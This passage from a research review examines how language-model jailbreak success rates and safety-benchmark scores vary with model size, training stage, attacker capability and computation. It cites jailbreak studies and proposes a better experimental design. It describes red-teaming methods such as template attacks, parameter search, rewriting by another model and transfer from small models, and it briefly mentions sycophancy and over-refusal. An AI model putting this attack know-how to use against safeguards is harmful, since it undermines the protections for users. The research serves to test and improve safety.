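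Safety also varies with training, even when model size stays the same. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked successive versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model released at several stages of training, in *Risk Under Pressure*. Simple template-based attacks succeeded on 50% of harmful requests after the model had learned from example answers, 67% after it had learned from preferences between answers, and 90% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Researchers who compared a small model from one stage with a large model from another could easily mistake this effect of training for an effect of size.

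Parameter count is also a poor proxy for capability. In Young's test, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking have the same number of parameters, but the second reasons at length before answering. The attacks succeeded on 97% of requests to the first and 42% of requests to the second, a gap that parameter count can't explain.

### Attackers improve too

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. They measured the capability of both sides by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For most targets, success depended on the gap between the two scores. If A is the attacker's score, T the target's score and S the attack success rate, their typical curve is

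$$\operatorname{logit}(S) = 1.73\,\bigl(\operatorname{logit}(A) - \operatorname{logit}(T)\bigr) - 0.79$$

where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)). The table shows what this formula predicts.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 80% | 65% |

If testers use the same attacker on each new model, its success rate will fall from 31% to 8% as the models improve. If the attacker improves as much as the models do, its success rate stays the same, and if it improves faster, the rate rises. All three results could be true of the same models.

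The curve doesn't isolate capability. Panfilov and colleagues would have preferred to measure the computation spent on each target's safety training, but they used the target's test score because developers rarely publish the computation figure. They also left out of the fit four early Llama models that were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training.

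The UK AI Security Institute's comparison used attacks that people devised in a competition. Its R² was only 0.097, and Davies describes the trend as slightly in favour of more capable models. Panfilov and colleagues used four existing types of attack, whereas people can invent new types when the old ones stop working. This may explain part of the difference in results.

### Counting the cost of an attack

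Attack success rates usually come from a fixed number of tries, but one try can take far more computation than another. In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues proposed compute-aware evaluation, which counts the arithmetic operations an attacker uses. They plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computation spent per request, and read off the computation needed to succeed on half. They compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, which they assume had the same kind of safety training. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest, with computation in trillions of operations.

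| Type of attack | Success within 10 tries, 0.5 billion parameters | Success within 10 tries, 7 billion | Computation to break half, 0.5 billion | Computation to break half, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search using the model's own parameters | 99% | 73% | 20 | 400 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 99% | 97% | 16 | 39 |
| Ready-made templates | 99% | 94% | 8 | 23 |

Templates succeed almost as often against the larger model as against the smaller one, but they need almost three times as much computation to break it. The parameter search needs twenty times as much computation on the larger model as on the smaller one. With a budget of 100 trillion operations per request, the search succeeds on more than half the requests against the smaller model but not against the larger one. With 400 trillion, it reaches half on both.

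However, most of the twentyfold increase in computation isn't evidence that the larger model is harder to fool. An attacker has to run the target many times during the search, and each run of a model about 15 times as large takes about 15 times as much computation. The total would therefore rise about fifteenfold even if the two models were equally easy to fool. A fair comparison should report the number of tries as well as the computation.

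An attacker may also avoid the extra effort by developing attacks on a small model and using them on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, attacks developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked for 15% of requests on Qwen3 8B, a newer model. The success rate never came close to 50%.

The experiments allowed at most ten tries, tested no model above 8 billion parameters and relied on another language model to judge the answers. They also didn't adapt the attacks to each model's defences, and doing so would probably have made the models look weaker.

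### Benchmarks that track capability

Scores on a safety benchmark can rise simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how often this happens. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' scores on many safety benchmarks. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

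| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Answering a fixed set of deliberately tricky language questions | 0.82 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three sets of attacks) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

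"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely tracked capability. It used the term "safetywashing" for developers presenting capability gains as safety progress, and recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

A property can still matter when it correlates highly with capability. If a benchmark measures something that makes models safer, the correlation is evidence that this kind of safety improves with capability. But a model that recognises moral norms need not follow them, and more capable models tended to do worse on the benchmarks for behaviour.

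Panfilov and colleagues cite the jailbreak results as agreeing with their own, but the correlations are negative, which means that more capable models resisted jailbreaks less well. With 26 models, the interval for the strongest of the three correlations runs from about −0.70 to −0.05, and the other two could be zero. The two studies used different models and attackers, so both may be right about the models they tested. The figures from 2024 also predate most of the safeguards on current systems.

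In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined whether safety benchmarks even measure the same thing. They collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks and applied a method designed for school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. The probability of a safe answer is

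$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty answers safely 73% of the time when *a* is 1 and 95% when *a* is 3.

For the 134 models with complete scores, a single "safety" ability explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three abilities explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling requests whose harm depends on context. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident that there are at least two abilities but less sure of a third.

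Some benchmarks even reward opposite behaviour. Scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated at −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a test of answering harmless ones. If each generation of models refused more of everything, a researcher could report that safety was rising or falling depending on the kind of test they chose, and an average of the two would hide the change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't compare these abilities with capability, so their analysis doesn't show whether any of them rises or falls as models improve.

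About ten well-chosen questions per model were enough to estimate scores on several of the benchmarks, so their method could make larger studies affordable. They also found that one model offered online had changed its behaviour within two months under the same name, so researchers who repeat a test through such a service may not be testing the same model.

### A better study

A better study would train a single family of models on the same text at perhaps eight sizes, and measure each model's capability directly rather than infer it from parameter count. Every model would get the same amount of safety training, measured by number of examples in one run and by computation in another, because Howe and colleagues found that larger models learn robustness from fewer examples but use more computation. Repeating the study with twice as much safety training would show how much the extra training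 helps, which the conditional claim depends on.

The specification has to stay fixed too, with the same requests and the same definition of a harmful answer. Keeping the requests the same is difficult because models differ in how many they refuse before any attack. In one of Howe and colleagues' tests, a Qwen2.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters refused 55.6% of harmful requests, while one with 14 billion refused 98.1%. If researchers attack only the requests that a model first refuses, they test the small model on a different and possibly easier set. They could avoid this by also reporting results for the requests that every model refuses.

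Researchers should test each model under two attack budgets, one that is the same for every model size and one that gives the attacker more computation and capability as the model grows. If attacks on larger models succeed less often under the fixed budget but more often under the growing one, larger models are safer only against attackers who don't improve.

The researchers should also report certified results for the same property. Suppose they can certify that a filter catches 60% of harmful prompts under any allowed alteration, while the best known attack leaves it catching 80%. The true worst case lies between those figures. If the certified figure falls as models grow but the figure under attack doesn't, the proof method may be getting looser while the models stay equally robust. If the figure under attack falls below the figure certified for smaller models, the larger models are less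 robust.

Howe and colleagues have come closest to this design, but they did not use certificates and worked mostly with simple classification tasks. They warn that experiments with fixed computation on a few model sizes support only limited conclusions, because changing the model's size or the computation used for attack or defense could drastically change the attack's success rate.

Eight sizes are fewer than Young's ten models, but a family of identically trained models has much less unexplained variation, so a trend is easier to detect. Training several copies at each size would show how much of the remaining variation is chance. The researchers should also decide in advance how large a decline would matter, for example two percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If the whole interval for the decline lies below two points, they can rule out a decline that large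 over the sizes they tested. If the interval runs from a ten-point fall to a ten-point rise, the result is inconclusive and they need more models.
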